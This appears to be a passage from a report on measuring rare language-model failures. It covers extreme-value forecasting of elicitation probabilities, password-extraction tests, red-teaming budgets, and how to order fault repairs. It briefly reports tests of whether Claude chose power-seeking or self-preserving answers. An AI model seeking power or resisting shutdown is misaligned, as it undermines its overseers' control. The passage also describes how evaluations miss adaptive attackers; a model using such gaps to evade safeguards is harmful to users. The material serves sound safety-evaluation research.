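One suggested way around this is to change the model only at a few decisive moments, which would keep most of the weight's factors at 1, as in the simulated traffic that Feng and colleagues used. Angell and colleagues switch back to the original model early, which works if the opening words decide the outcome, but an agent's decisive moment may come hours into a task. For conversations with several turns, Angell and colleagues propose adding a simulated user, and the estimate would then depend on how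 realistic that user is.

Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying extrapolation to a whole test procedure. A tester could run a multi-turn red-teaming program against increasingly unsafe versions of a model, record how often it succeeds, and extend the trend to the real model. This would avoid calculating weights for long conversations. But it would estimate only the program's success rate, and the tester would still have to find out how often users behave like the program.

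## Whether the average input or the worst input matters

An exact failure rate is enough for some decisions about a model, but not all. It is the right figure for accidents, because multiplying it by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures. A chatbot that fails once in a billion requests and receives a billion requests a day will fail about once a day. If every failure does the same harm, the total harm is the same whether one prompt causes all the failures or they are spread across a million prompts.

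Determined attackers drop the prompts that fail, keep the ones that work, and change tactics when the developer patches the model, so their prompts don't come from a fixed distribution. The relevant measure is then the least effort an attacker needs to succeed with any input. That includes the effort of finding the input, which everyone else can skip once someone publishes it.

Average and worst-case failure rates can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model C fails on one in a million ordinary requests, but always complies if the request includes an odd phrase that ordinary users never type. Model D fails on one in 10,000 ordinary requests, but even the most effective prompt makes it comply only 1% of the time. In a billion ordinary requests, C fails 1,000 times and D fails 100,000 times. An attacker who knows the best prompt for each model needs one attempt against C and an average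 of 100 against D.

Attackers also differ in how often they need an attack to succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues argue that success within a large number of attempts reflects operational risk better than success on a single attempt. That holds for an attacker who wants one harmful answer and can keep asking. Someone trying to hijack an AI agent may need an attack that works every time, because a failed attempt could raise the alarm. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. A prompt that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a one-in-10-billion chance of succeeding all ten times.

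### From 1,000 queries to 100,000

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied a case between the average input and the worst input an attacker could find. They asked how high the highest elicitation probability will be if users send n queries from a known distribution. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. This matters because a developer may be able to test only 1,000 queries before a release that will bring millions.

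One reply per query gives little to work with, because a query with a one-in-1,000 chance of a harmful reply and one with a one-in-a-billion chance will both usually get a harmless one. Their elicitation probabilities show which is closer to failure. The forecasting method works as follows:

1. The tester estimates the elicitation probability, p, of each evaluation query.
2. The tester converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
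3. For the ten highest scores, the tester plots the logarithm of S, the share of queries that score higher, against ψ, and fits a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. The forecast for n queries is the score that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which the tester converts back into a probability.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest and lowest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest of many independent draws approaches one of three shapes. For one of these, the *Gumbel distribution*, the share of draws above a high score ψ is approximately

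S = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β),

where μ and β are constants. Its logarithm is a straight line, so every tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest score by about the same amount.

The theory doesn't guarantee that elicitation probabilities follow the Gumbel shape rather than one of the other two. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel shape by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of the computation used rises. They expected a similar pattern because sampling more queries and keeping the best is also a kind of optimisation.

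Suppose one evaluation query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on this scale means it will shrink by a third again each time the queries become ten times rarer.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Evaluation |
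| 1,000 | 0.01% | Evaluation |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or one of two related base models would answer with a particular harmful sentence, or with its key word. They then forecast results for much larger sets of queries by taking 100 to 1,000 of these queries and fitting a line to the ten highest scores. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores.

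| Forecast | Typical error, line through top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 19-fold | 330-fold |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. The forecasts improved with more evaluation queries. With 900 queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give developers a false sense of security, and the line produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

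Many of the large errors involved tiny probabilities, since a model rarely produces any particular sentence word for word. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. The typical error was 1.5-fold, compared with threefold if they assumed that the highest probability in the evaluation set would not rise in deployment. When no evaluation query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a deployment query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

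They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, or by 14 points when the model had not favoured the bad answer under any evaluation prompt. Multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model acts in open-ended tasks.

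The method was less successful at directing a search. A red-teamer with a fixed budget could generate queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or a tenth to a hundredth as many with the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, which is when the choice matters most.

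The forecasts of the highest probability extended to at most 90,000 queries, and at most 900 times the size of the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but they could not check this, and their forecasts tended to overestimate by more as they extrapolated further.

### What the evaluation set leaves out

The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even if they do, a small evaluation set can miss a rare kind of query. Suppose one user in 10,000 writes in a language that the safety training neglected, and the chatbot gives these users harmful replies 90% of the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has only a 9.5% chance of including one of their queries. If it includes none, the forecast for 100,000 queries might be the 1.7% from the earlier table, although about ten of those queries will have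 a 90% chance of causing harm.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public chat collection. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, a very small set, the forecast was too low for all 11 models, by factors of 5 to 246. Each factor is the median error at the deployment size where the forecast did worst for that model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

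Forecasts can also be too high. With 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts were too high on average for four of the five other measures they tried, including the length and toxicity of replies. They suggest that three of these measures were approaching a natural ceiling while the straight line kept rising. Fitting the line to only ten scores also tends to push forecasts up, which may help explain the overestimates that Jones and colleagues found. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by always adding or subtracting the same margin.

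Forecast errors are much larger when evaluation prompts differ from deployment prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum told a small model to keep a password secret, then forecast how likely the most effective prompt was to extract it. The typical error was about 60-fold when they drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same mix, and about 5,000-fold when they evaluated with only the mildest kind of prompt and deployed the other kinds. In the second case, the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. They also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ enormously in their extremes, so a forecast can be badly wrong even if the evaluation queries resemble real ones overall.

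Their proposed solution is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold and also made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, strong training left the models unable to give usable replies, but a later, gentler version reduced the error about threefold and barely changed the model. The training needs samples of the expected deployment queries, so it doesn't protect against kinds of queries nobody anticipated.

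Angell and colleagues addressed another weakness by replacing the fixed harmful sentences with reweighted estimates of the chance of any harmful reply. They took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, put 30% in an evaluation set and used it to predict the worst results in the other 70%, the deployment set. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and a random split would put rewordings of most requests in both.

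The average can also change over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) recommends calculating a model's accuracy separately for each month or year of data and extending the trend. This led to better deployment decisions than ignoring dates did. But a trend in ordinary accuracy may reveal little about rare failures.

Such forecasts don't cover an attacker who adapts to the model. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers would keep drawing queries from the same source, and acknowledge that real ones may not. A search for the worst input can also mislead, by finding failures too rare to matter or missing real ones. Jones and colleagues therefore suggest using both forecasting and search, because they rely on different assumptions.

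### Repairing a hundred faults or one

The choice between average and worst also affects which faults developers find and repair. Frankl and colleagues judge testing by *delivered reliability*, the reliability of the program after developers have repaired everything the tests exposed. Suppose failure region i causes failures at rate q_i in real use, and each test has a probability d_i of finding it. If developers fully repair every region they find and introduce no new faults, the expected failure rate after T tests is

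Σ q_i × (1 − d_i)^T.

For random sampling from real use, d_i equals q_i. A guided search with a higher d_i for every region always delivers a more reliable program than random sampling does. The result is less certain if the search is better at finding some regions and worse at finding others.

Consider a chatbot with one common fault, which affects one in 10,000 requests, and 100 rare faults, each of which affects one in 10 million. Together they cause 11 failures per 100,000 requests. A guided search has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding each rare fault with each test, but never reaches the common one. After 20,000 tests, the results would be:

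| Method | Expected number of faults found | Failures per 100,000 requests after repair |
|---|---|---|
| No testing | 0 | 11 |
| Guided search | 100 | 10 |
| Random sampling | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The search finds almost a hundred times as many faults, but random sampling leaves the chatbot about four times as reliable because it will probably find the common fault. Frankl and colleagues call this kind of situation the "debugger's nightmare", in which debugging seems to succeed but hardly improves the program.

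A guided search can leave a lower failure rate on average than random sampling and still be less likely to meet a target. In one example, a large region of inputs causes failures in 1% of uses and five small regions cause failures in 0.1% each. The developers want a total failure rate of 1% or less, so they must repair either the large region or all five small ones. They have six tests. A search that aims one test at each region has a 50% chance of finding each small region and a 1% chance of finding the large one. It has a 97% chance of finding at least one region, compared with 9% for random sampling, but only a 4.1% chance of meeting the target, compared with 5.8%. After repairs, the average failure rate is 1.24% with the search and 1.44% with random sampling. Random sampling is therefore the better choice for developers who must meet the target, although the search gives a slightly better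 average result.

The better method can also change as testing continues. In another example, a search is good at finding the largest of 20 regions but poor at finding the rest. After 400 tests, it leaves a failure rate of 0.23%, compared with 0.25% for random sampling. The two rates are equal after about 1,300 tests. After 10,000, random sampling has reduced the rate to 0.07%, while the search has levelled off at 0.19%.

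Supporters of search can reply that these calculations treat all failures as equally bad. Suppose the chatbot's common fault produces a tasteless joke, while each failure from a rare fault does 1,000 times as much harm. If a joke counts as one unit of harm, the common fault causes 10 units per 100,000 requests and the rare faults cause 1,000. Repairing the rare faults would remove 99% of the harm, so search would be a much better method. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that they measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures, and they suggest applying their analysis separately to each level of severity.

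This reply is strongest for catastrophes, which may be both the worst failures and the hardest to sample. Frankl and colleagues agree that when failures are extremely rare, only a targeted search offers any hope of improving the program further, but they add that it can't show how reliable the program has become.

When several attacks lead to the same harmful result, a developer defending against attackers should block the cheapest first, even if no ordinary user has ever triggered it. Suppose three such attacks cost $10, $1,000 and $100,000. Blocking only the cheapest raises the attacker's minimum cost to $1,000, while blocking the other two leaves it at $10. Frequency and average harm don't account for this cost, so neither gives the right order of repairs against attackers.

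### Matching the evidence to the decision

| Decision | What the developer needs to know | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether accidents are rare enough for release | Upper limit on expected harm at the planned volume of use | Distribution-matched sampling, with reweighting or forecasts for rarer failures |
| Which fault to repair first | Harm that each repair would prevent | Search to find faults, then samples of real use and a judgement of severity |
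| Which of two models is safer | The same quantity for both models | The same inputs and number of attempts, with the judge checked on each model |
| Whether a model can resist attack | Cost of the cheapest successful attack | Adaptive search with a stated budget, level of access and detection rate |

A release threshold should start from the amount of harm the developer will accept. If the limit is ten serious failures a day at a billion requests a day, p must be below one in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing this with random sampling would take 300 million draws without a failure. A developer who can't judge that many replies has to rely on reweighting or extrapolation, and should state the assumptions behind the estimate. Williams and colleagues warn that a forecast holds only for the kind of traffic sampled.

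A developer can check those assumptions by releasing the model gradually. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real use and updating the line as queries arrive. The developer could then forecast how much longer the model can run before the risk becomes too high. This forecast would use current queries and wouldn't extrapolate as far, but it would still miss a sudden change in how people use the model.

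Search followed by sampling works best for deciding which faults to repair first. Once a search has found a fault, the developer can check a sample of real conversations for that fault alone. If it doesn't appear in a large sample, the repair can wait unless the fault is severe or an attacker could trigger it easily.

Comparing models only on how they behave under identical conditions doesn't require a realistic distribution of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turned random numbers into prompts using the vocabulary of a separate language model, so every model could be tested on the same distribution. They then varied the prompts that produced the longest or most repetitive replies, raising the threshold for length or repetition in stages and tracking the probabilities. The method needs only a model's replies, and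 produced estimates for 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 tests.

Eshra and colleagues say that these probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The estimates varied substantially with the model used to generate the prompts, so a ranking of models based on one set of prompts might not hold for another. The number of attempts can also change the ranking, so a developer choosing between two models should compare them at the number that matches the risk in question.

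A security claim needs evidence from people or programs that tried hard to break the model. Even 300 million ordinary conversations without a failure don't establish a minimum effort for a successful attack, because perhaps none of those users were trying to cause one. A useful claim would specify the attackers' skills, budget and access, and report how many planted weaknesses they found with the same effort. Access matters because an attack that uses gradients requires the model's weights, so its success doesn't by itself show that someone who can only send messages could cause the same failure. But anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run the attack.
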